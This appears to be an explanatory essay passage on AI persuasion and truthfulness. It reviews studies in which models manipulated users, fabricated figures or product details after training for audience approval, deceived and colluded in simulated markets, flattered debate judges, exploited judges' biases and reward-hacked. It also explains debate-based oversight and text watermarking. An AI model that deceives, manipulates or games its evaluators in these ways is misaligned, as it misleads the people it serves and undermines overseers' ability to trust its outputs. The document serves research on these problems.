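|---|---|---|---|
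| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The difference between the two versions of Gemini was statistically significant only for supplements. The manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference that people already had, both in finance (49% against 42%) and for supplements (59% against 50%). But it didn't get people to do more. After the policy conversations, for example, 15% of people in each group gave up part of their bonus for a donation.

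The supplement results are an exception, but they may reflect the weakness of the version told not to deceive as much as the effect of manipulation. That version did no better than the cards, and participants found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful on health, possibly because of its safeguards. Pressure may help a persuader most when the rest of the conversation is poor.

Some cues may even backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. But the finding on fear and guilt fits the goodbye experiments with companion apps, in which needy and possessive messages made people want to quit.

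Flattery, which wasn't among DeepMind's eight cues, may be more useful to a manipulator. Of the persuasion strategies Jones and colleagues coded, flattery was most strongly associated with success, including when they looked only at the advisor's first message. That is also a correlation, but flattery in a first message is less likely to be a reaction to someone who has already given in.

Akbulut and colleagues did not compare manipulation with full honesty, because even the more restrained Gemini used some manipulative cues and had a hidden agenda, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules restrict. A second language model counted the cues, and it was right on only 57% of a set of difficult examples. The safest reading is that more than tripling the rate of manipulative cues made Gemini little or no more persuasive on public policy, the topic closest to public debate.

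### A true case needs evidence

If lies and pressure add so little to a true case, something else must be persuading people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to identify it by removing parts of a debunking conversation one at a time. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they believed, with an average confidence of about 80 out of 100, and the AI always argued against it.

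| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI announces beforehand that it wants to change the person's mind | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a detectable difference. Without evidence, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. It often asked people to think about those affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

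Most of what a strict norm might demand of a speaker therefore didn't measurably reduce the debunker's persuasiveness. It could reveal its aim and drop the rapport-building, and it didn't need to overwhelm anyone, since the short version worked with half as many words and a third fewer claims. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so announcing the aim could still make the debunker moderately less persuasive.

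A truthfulness rule puts a speaker with a true case at a disadvantage only when the speaker has little evidence to offer. The version without facts lost about two-thirds of its effect, though this somewhat overstates the problem because the researchers also removed reasoning, which an honest speaker always keeps. But in the first hours after an attack, or on a topic that few journalists have covered, the honest answer may be that nobody knows yet. An unbound speaker can then invent details that a bound speaker cannot.

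In the conspiracy experiments, one side was nearly always false, so it is easy to see how much a truthfulness rule hinders a persuader. Many persuaders have good evidence for only some of their claims. A campaign may have good evidence that its housing plan would lower rents but poor evidence that it would pay for itself. A truthfulness rule doesn't affect the first argument but weakens the second, so the harm to the campaign depends on how much its pitch relies on the second. The campaign can recover some of the lost persuasiveness by talking only about rents, as long as the rule doesn't also forbid paltering.

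## Language models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o lied because its prompt allowed it to. A model can also drift into false claims when its trainer only wants it to win, because training on the messages an audience prefers reinforces whatever those messages contain. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models this way and found that both usually became less honest. (The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value.)

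### One round of training

El and Zou set up three contests. In the sales contest, a model turns an Amazon description of an electronics product into a pitch; in the election contest, it turns a congressional candidate's biography into a short speech; and in the social media contest, it turns a news article into a post. Each contest had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Hackenburg and colleagues tuned for political persuasion.

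GPT-4o mini played the audience by taking on 20 personas, mostly film characters. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A round of sales training went as follows:

1. The model receives a product description and an instruction to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". It writes two pitches, each with some reasoning beforehand.
2. Each of the 20 personas reads both pitches, comments on them and picks the product they would buy. They see only the pitches, not the original description.
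3. The pitch that most personas picked wins, and El and Zou discard the other.
4. They train the model to reproduce the winning pitches and the reasoning behind them.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou tried a second method, text feedback, which also trains the model to predict the personas' comments. Unlike a choice alone, the comments may show which parts of a pitch worked.

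The trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products. GPT-4o separately checked every message for misbehavior. In sales, it looked for claims that could count as unfair or deceptive under US consumer law, such as saying a watch case was silicone when the description didn't mention the material. In the other two contests, it counted any number that wasn't in the source text as "disinformation". For example, one trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the figure in the article was at least 78. This definition includes small slips but misses invented quotes or events that involve no numbers.

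### Small changes behind large percentages

El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two figures in each pair are not directly comparable, because the gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate and the increases in misbehavior are relative to a low starting rate. Pairing them makes the gains look small next to the added deception.

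Two of the pairs also combine results from different models or training methods, and only the social media pair describes a single trained model. The 6.3% comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation rate by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama after text feedback. In the election pair, the vote figure comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen.

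The table shows each model after text feedback, so that every row describes one trained model.

| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Sales (misrepresentation) | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
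| Elections (disinformation) | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections (disinformation) | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |
| Social media (disinformation) | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |

Llama's 14% increase on the sales task amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of messages three times, and its counts for the untrained Llama ranged from 18 to 26, so this increase could easily be noise. Qwen's increase on social media is much less likely to be noise, because the number of posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 and the three checks of the trained model's posts nearly agreed.

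El and Zou also counted populist phrases such as "take back" in the campaign speeches. Qwen's rate rose from 26.7% to 29.9% after text feedback. They treat populist language as misbehavior but accept that it can reflect genuine public sentiment, and a candidate can say "fight for the people" without deceiving anyone.

### Where the pattern failed

Llama invented fewer figures on social media after training, although its posts became more popular. Its rate was almost five times Qwen's before training and still slightly higher after both were trained.

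The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models beat their untrained versions in every contest, and misrepresentation and populist language increased again. But election disinformation was unchanged on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly. Training for popularity evidently doesn't always make a model less accurate, since Qwen won more often on social media after rejection fine-tuning for this audience while inventing slightly fewer figures.

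Qwen's sales results also raise doubt about whether deception spread because customers rewarded it. With the original audience, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40% or 57%, depending on the training method, but Qwen won hardly any more contests. If customers had been rewarding deception, its wins should have increased too. Training a model on its own writing may make it somewhat less careful, regardless of which pitches win. El and Zou could have checked this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches, but they didn't.

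### Why the instruction to stay truthful didn't hold

All three prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source, but nothing in the training enforced it. The simulated customers couldn't tell that the silicone was invented because they never saw the product description. If the pitch with the silicone won, the training made similar pitches more likely. Because the model wrote these pitches in response to a prompt with that instruction, it may also have learned to interpret the instruction loosely.

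An accuracy rule worked much better in the conspiracy experiments, where no training worked against it. A prompt can probably restrain a model that already tends to follow it, but is a weak safeguard against training that rewards violations.

### How much of the gain came from false claims

Invented figures can explain only a small part of Qwen's success on social media. The share of posts containing them rose by about 3.1 percentage points. If all of these extra posts won their contests, when otherwise half would have won, the win rate would rise by about 1.6 points, roughly a fifth of the 7.5-point gain. The same calculation for Llama's sales pitches explains less than 0.2 points of a 5.9-point gain.

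The true share could be larger, since GPT-4o's check missed falsehoods that didn't involve numbers. But most of the improvement probably came from better writing or from a style that GPT-4o mini favors. A company that discarded false pitches before training might therefore keep most of the gain. El and Zou suggest using checks like theirs during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every kind of misbehavior.

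### Human audiences and real clicks

*Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a commentary from DeepLearning.AI, calls the small simulated audience a significant limitation. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), which tested whether rewording news made it seem less biased to readers, supports this concern. Its first experiment found no effect on human readers but found one on all six GPT models playing readers, including GPT-4o mini, the model El and Zou used as their audience.

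El and Zou did test one trained model on people. They showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated 55.9%. (The statistical test treats the choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so the result is less certain than it looks.)

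This shows that the training made pitches more appealing to people, but it provides almost no evidence about deception. If the pitches were typical, only one or two of the 49 would have misrepresented the product. The participants also didn't buy anything, so none of them could find out that a watch case wasn't silicone and return it.

Headlines provide a better test because researchers can train on what real readers clicked. The news site Upworthy ran thousands of A/B tests, which show randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2025) used such data to study how to train a model to write headlines. When a model was trained only to prefer the winning headlines, the share of its headlines containing "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, according to an abstract of the research, *From What Works to Why It Works*. *Engaging Content,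 Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

This is the closest to a replication with a human audience, and the shift in style is far larger than any El and Zou found. But it measures sensationalism, and a headline can be sensational without making a false claim.

Wang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had a language model propose reasons why one headline had beaten another, tested those reasons on more data, and trained the headline-writing model on the ones that held up. Human judges preferred the new headlines, and the vocabulary stayed varied. The proposed reasons include curiosity gaps, which withhold something the reader wants to know. Companion apps kept people talking in much the same way, by promising "one more thing", so a model trained to write better headlines may still manipulate readers.

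Meta has gone further and put a model trained on clicks into its advertising system. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers took past ads that differed only in wording and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text the reward model scored highly.

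For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama, which was trained on audience reactions, or an older model that imitated selected ads. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%. This confirms that training on audience reactions works in a real market, and shows that companies had good commercial reasons to do it before El and Zou ran their simulations.

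Jiang and colleagues don't report whether AdLlama's ads were less accurate, and the limitations they list include creativity and tone but not accuracy. A model that rewrites ads for thousands of businesses might easily add a detail that isn't in the original. But an advertiser had to approve each version, and advertisers usually know their own products. Meta could have another model compare AdLlama's text with each advertiser's original, much as El and Zou did. More recent systems are trained on results even closer to a sale. *RELATE* (2026), for example, describes an ad-writing system that is rewarded partly for conversions, such as purchases.

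### What happens after the sale

The sales simulation ends when the customer chooses, but a real seller who falsely advertises a silicone case may later face returns, bad reviews and legal action. An anonymous account that inflates a death toll risks much less, so the social media simulation is probably more realistic than the sales one. El and Zou expect that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might penalize fabrication.

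In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people do once they learn that an AI has steered them. Their 2,012 participants each chose an e-book they could keep or exchange for a $1 bonus. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to push them.

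After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. The stakes were tiny, though, and nobody had to decide whether to use the chatbot again.

The five chatbots tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had no special training and did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded. A business can therefore get a large commercial effect just by prompting a model whose developer is bound by non-manipulation norms. The gains from training are much smaller and matter mostly to companies that reach enough people to make a few extra clicks per thousand views valuable.

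Simulated markets give mixed evidence on whether longer relationships restrain deception. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders described their abilities to an AI client that couldn't check their claims. After one session, each bidder rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the rewriting raised six models' win rates from 2–10% to 20–48%, and a larger share of their statements became deceptive. The client never learned whether the winner could do the work. Bidders encouraged to be honest also did well, but some made more false claims per session than bidders without that guidance, so the experiment gives little evidence of how a truthful bidder would fare.

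In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had thirteen leading models run vending-machine businesses against the same rivals for a simulated year. The models had no competitive training and no instructions about honesty. Of their 2,583 emails to each other, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. Most of these were false claims, many of which may have been honest mistakes.

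The odds of such an email fell by about 10% with each simulated month. The models may have settled into a routine after testing each other early on, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause. In a third simulation, reported in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), reputation scores combined with warranties nearly eliminated deception by sellers, except during price wars.

### When a bound developer's customers fine-tune

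A developer can follow a non-manipulation norm throughout its own training and then let a customer train the model further on sales results. This further training can teach the model to lie even if the customer doesn't want it to. The winning pitches will mostly look like ordinary advertising, and without the original product description, the developer can't tell when the model has invented a detail, such as a claim that the product contains silicone.

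OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's job to train GPT-4o mini for elections but accepted their sales and social media jobs. After rejection fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini won 58.1% of its sales contests against the original model, a bigger gain than either open-weight model made with the same audience. El and Zou don't report whether it also misrepresented products more often, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's safety training would have limited any increase in misrepresentation.

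A developer could require customers to supply the source material with the winning messages, remove any false messages before training, and compare the new model's accuracy with the original's. These steps would guard against an invented product material or death toll more reliably than a sentence in the prompt. They would do less about exaggeration and selective emphasis, which are harder to check against a source.

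These checks apply only to customers who keep using OpenAI's services. A campaign that OpenAI turns away can cheaply train an open-weight model instead, since training one of El and Zou's 8-billion-parameter models takes one or two hours on a single data-center chip.

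## When rival speakers correct each other

When a campaign trains a model to win votes, its opponents can tell voters what the model made up. The marketplace of ideas depends on such corrections. Economists have proved that competition between self-interested speakers can reveal the truth, and AI researchers have had models debate each other in front of a judge. The results are encouraging when the audience hears both sides and knows something about the speakers, but public debate often meets neither condition.

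### Speakers who can omit but not lie

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether a decision maker can rely on people with a stake in the decision. In their model, speakers can leave facts out but cannot lie, because the listener can verify anything they disclose.

A shrewd listener may need only one speaker to learn the truth. Suppose someone selling a car has a mechanic's report that grades it from one (worst) to five, and doesn't show it. A buyer who knows the report exists can assume the worst and offer the price of a grade-one car. Any seller with a better grade then gains by showing the report, so only grade-one sellers stay silent and the buyer's assumption is right.

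This reasoning fails if the buyer doesn't know about the report or about the seller's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition doesn't generally rescue such a buyer, but that it can if the speakers' interests are opposed enough. A rival dealer, for example, would gladly publish the bad grade. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarize the central result: if, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants it known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, no speaker can gain by changing strategy alone.)

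Like GPT-4o under the accuracy rule in the conspiracy experiments, these speakers can mislead by omission but must avoid false claims. If one of them cites the 1979 finding of a probable conspiracy to kill Kennedy but omits that the sound recording behind it was later discredited, an opponent can supply the missing fact. Rivalry therefore has a good chance of correcting paltering. It has a worse chance against an unbound speaker, who can invent a recording that the listener has no way to check.

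### Why competition can backfire

Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competing speakers reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. In their model, speakers choose which tests to run, and everyone sees the results.

In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it will probably work well for them. Each company can publish a test that tells every patient whether its own drug will work, or publish nothing. The table shows the share of patients who buy from a company, depending on what it and its rival do.

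| | Rival publishes nothing | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company publishes nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes | 20% | 34% |

A company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent, although each would sell to 34% of patients instead of 25% if both published. If the companies colluded, they would both publish, and patients would be better informed. If each company could also test the other's drug, each would expose its rival's failures, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

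The general condition is that each speaker, whatever the others disclose, can alone raise the audience's information to any higher level the group could reach together. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this setting Blackwell-connected. They prove that the condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that, whatever the speakers want, colluding speakers never inform an audience better than competing ones. It is sufficient because if collusion would reveal more, at least one speaker must prefer that outcome and could bring it about alone, so the less informative outcome wasn't an equilibrium.

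Rivals therefore need to be able to examine each other's claims, which they can't do when a chatbot makes them in private.

### Competing AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to AI advisers whose makers all want something different from what the user wants, and examines when competition makes up for the lack of a single trustworthy adviser.

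Suppose two drug companies each offer doctors an AI adviser. Both companies want patients to recover, but each also gains 0.2 points when a doctor prescribes its own drug and loses 0.2 when the doctor prescribes the other's. Neither adviser is neutral, but the average of their payoffs is exactly the patient's recovery, because the biases cancel. The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff:

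|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

Here Uᵢ is what adviser i gets if the user takes action a when the truth is y, and u is what the user gets. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, and c is any constant. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the advisers' payoffs, and ε is the largest gap between the chosen average and the user's payoff. In the drug example, ε is zero.

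Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. The argument has three steps:

1. If any one adviser switched to being perfectly helpful, the user could ignore the others and do at least as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.
2. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either.
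3. That average stays within ε of the user's payoff (apart from the constant) both before and after the switch. The switch therefore can't improve the user's payoff by more than 2ε, so the user was already within 2ε of the ideal.

This proof requires that the user would act the same way whichever adviser became helpful. That holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could teach the user the best action. The guarantee holds without this requirement if the user tries every adviser and then relies only on the best one. The user doesn't need to know the weights in either version.

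The condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Collina and colleagues prompted a language model in 100 different ways to rate films, and compared its ratings with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had 71% less error than the best single version. A plain average did worse than the best single version, so polling many chatbots is no substitute for weighting their answers well.

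The guarantee breaks down when all the advisers share a bias. Suppose every adviser gains b points whenever the user keeps chatting instead of logging off. No weighted average removes that bonus, and the best constant only splits the error evenly between chatting and logging off. This makes ε equal to b/2, so the guarantee allows the user to lose up to b. Competition between companion apps that all profit from longer conversations may therefore do nothing to stop the apps from pressuring departing users to stay.

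Correction also fails when advisers ignore their rivals. In a courtroom example, two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, the defense lawyer always wants an acquittal, and each plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict anyway. The defense lawyer correctly identifies every innocent defendant but also presents half of the guilty ones as innocent, the most he can include with the judge still acquitting. The judge decides a third of all cases wrongly, the same share as if every defendant were convicted. If the prosecutor knew what the defense was doing, he would have a reason to expose the guilty defendants.

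A third problem arises when a company has to offer the same model to everybody, as with open-weight models. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) constructed such a market in which no user learns anything useful. A company may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even though withholding it hurts every user. If companies can tailor their models to each user, a version of the original guarantee holds again. This unusual argument for personalization depends on the assumption that users can tell which model serves them best.

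Both papers also assume that users know how each adviser behaves and draw the right conclusions. Lying does so little harm in these models because someone who knows that an adviser always praises its own drug will ignore the praise. People who read an anonymous post usually don't know how the poster behaves.

### An audience that can't tell speakers apart

Suppose rival speakers don't correct each other, and a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Honest speakers investigate and report correctly 90% of the time, while unbound speakers always say "true". A listener hears one speaker at random and knows the share of unbound speakers, u, but can't tell which kind of speaker this is.

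If the claim is true, the listener hears "true" from 90% of the honest speakers and all of the unbound ones, so the probability is 0.9(1 − u) + u, or 0.9 + 0.1u. If the claim is false, 10% of the honest speakers and all of the unbound ones say "true", which gives 0.1 + 0.9u. Because the claim was equally likely to be true or false, the belief that "true" justifies is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

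P(claim is true, given "true") = (0.9 + 0.1u) / (1 + u)

| Share of unbound speakers | Belief in the claim after "true" | Belief that it is false after "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 54% | 90% |

The last column never changes because only honest speakers say "false". Unbound speakers therefore greatly reduce the credibility of an honest speaker who confirms a true claim, but not of one who denies a false claim. This asymmetry depends on the unbound speakers all giving the same answer. If half of them always said "true" and half always said "false", either report would justify only 70% confidence when 50% of speakers are unbound, and 58% when 80% are.

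If listeners can identify the speakers, an honest "true" is again right 90% of the time, however many unbound speakers there are, and an unbound "true" provides no information. Someone who hears only one report and has to guess still won't be right more often. With a 50% unbound share, the guess is right 70% of the time either way, because identifying an unbound speaker leaves the listener with a coin flip. Identification helps listeners know which reports to act on. Without it, a patient who wants to be at least 80% sure before acting could use only the "false" reports, a quarter of the total. With it, the patient could use every honest report, half of the total.

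Hearing more speakers helps a lot. Suppose a listener hears ten speakers, each with an 80% chance of being unbound, and the honest ones make their mistakes independently. If all ten say "true", the claim is 86% likely to be true. If eight say "true" and two say "false", it is 95% likely to be false, because only honest speakers say "false" in this example. People who just count speakers will side with the eight. Even when most speakers are unbound, a debate can inform people who hear everyone and know roughly how many are unbound.

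Speakers not bound by the norms have good reason to avoid being identified as such. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) models a journalist who reports expert opinion to voters, and two rival interests that can pay for credentialed advocates. If voters can't distinguish these advocates from independent experts, the credential no longer identifies an honest speaker. Certificates for AI speakers would face the same risk.

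### How correction fails

The two dissenters help only if the listener hears them. If a feed would show someone ten "true" reports whether or not the claim is true, those reports justify no more than 50% confidence. A reader who doesn't know about the selection would be 86% sure. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes nobody can drown out other speakers with useless messages, but a language model makes drowning them out easy. In a private chat, there may be no rival at all. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) deals with that case, in which the user's benefit depends entirely on how much a single misaligned adviser reveals.

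Rebutting a claim usually takes more work than making one. A model can invent a government document in seconds, while a reporter may need a day to establish that it doesn't exist. If an operator publishes 100 invented stories in the time it takes opponents to rebut five, 95 go unanswered, even if every rebuttal is convincing.

Honest speakers may also wait for each other to make the correction. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that information is free, and point out that otherwise it becomes a public good, which people tend to undersupply. Suppose a rebuttal costs $500 and is worth $20 to each of 100 news sites. Together they would gain $2,000, but no site would gain enough to pay for it alone.

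A rival with a lot at stake will make the effort to gather evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole that when gathering evidence takes money or effort, hiring two advocates with opposed interests can work better than hiring one neutral investigator. A candidate accused of corruption will therefore answer quickly. Few people have that much reason to rebut a rumor about laboratories in Armenia, which helps explain why chatbots find so little reliable coverage of such claims. AI also makes rebuttals easier to produce, and the corrections in the conspiracy experiments took only minutes. But someone still has to notice the claim and reach the people who believed it.

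Audiences may also prefer speakers who flatter them. The guarantee for users who pick one adviser assumes that they pick the one that serves them best. In the conspiracy experiments, people gave higher ratings to the AI that misled them, so if users chose advisers by those ratings, competition would favor the misleading adviser.

Honest speakers can all make the same mistake. If ten of them rely on the same flawed article, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one report. Chatbots from rival companies are trained on much of the same web text, so asking a second chatbot may be less of a check than it seems.

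### AI debates before a judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong.

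The best-known early success came from Khan and colleagues in 2024. Their debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate led judges to more accurate answers than consultancy did, and making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues found weak or no benefits when judges could see all the material. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, not from better checking of arguments. Retrieving evidence is still useful in public debate, where people rarely have it in front of them.

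In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited the human judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic. The table shows how often judges picked the true statement.

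| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who talked to a single consultant didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group did, but it had started ten points lower, so it had more room to rise. It ended only about eight points above chance, so people were still often wrong after a debate.

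Combining several people's judgments helped somewhat. When groups voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate before voting produced no measurable further gain.

Discussion helped AI judges only when the panel mixed different models. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58% to 64% during discussion, while panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. In the uniform panels, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, while the mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

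Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems, which have definite right answers. One model proposed a solution, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it.

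Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging, since a single critique may provide most of the benefit. But a judge can test a program on an example, while a newspaper reader can seldom check a claim in a similar way.

It is less clear whether liars argue worse. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured four models' opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, then had the models debate each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the models' opinions, it rated the arguments that went against the models' beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

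The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment measured the advantage of sincerity, not of truth. Debaters may have done better with their own opinions because the judge shared them, since in the main format the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time when different models debated the same question. If sincerity does help, it would also help a model that someone has retrained to believe propaganda.

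The same experiment produced an example of flattery. Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge's personality conflicted with the model's own opinion, and let it choose a side. Models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favor.

A debater can exploit human judges' cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), most judges sided with the debater who did this, and few mentioned the bias when they explained their decision. Judges who looked for inconsistencies seemed to resist better, but there were only eight of them.

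All these experiments guarantee that both sides are heard, which public debate doesn't. A developer can guarantee this too when training a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that models trained with debate were less likely to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring than models given standard training on AI feedback. But only developers who want more honest models have a reason to train them this way.

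## Provenance marks and honesty certificates

Listeners who can identify honest speakers know which reports to act on, even when the norms don't bind most speakers. AI companies now attach signed records to the files their models produce and embed statistical watermarks in text, images and sound. Both show where something came from, but correctly marked output can still contain a lie. Some researchers have therefore proposed honesty certificates, in which a third party vouches that an AI speaker keeps to honesty standards and anyone can check the claim.

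### Signed records

The main open standard for signed records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. It calls the records Content Credentials. They work as follows:

1. The camera, editing program or AI model that produces a file writes a list of statements about it, such as its date, its edits and any use of AI.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and adds it to the list.
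3. The software signs the list with a private key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash and compares the two.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the list. To find out who that was, the viewer's software follows a chain of certificates of the same type that secure websites use (C2PA, 2025). One authority vouches for the signer, a higher authority may vouch for that one, and so on until the chain reaches an authority on a trust list.

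A credential can show that a photo of a protest came from a certain news agency and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the protest happened where the caption says. A propaganda site can also sign its own fabrications. Even the record of origin can be wrong. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

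The record is also easily lost when someone takes a screenshot or converts the file to another format. The *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight large platforms. All eight removed the marker, and only YouTube added a warning, in a description that viewers had to open, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the record online, which helps only if somebody looks it up using a watermark or a fingerprint of the image.

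A broader test in March 2026 had better but still poor results. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes posting more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label them. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Much of the failure came from mundane problems with reading metadata. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, explains that Instagram seems to read one metadata format and LinkedIn another, while Pinterest reads both but can't interpret Google's version.

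### Watermarks in the choice of words

Text loses its metadata when it is copied, so a text watermark has to be in the wording. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model normally picks each word at random from a few likely candidates. After "the weather today was cold and", for example, either "grey" or "overcast" could come next. The watermark replaces the random number used for this choice with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

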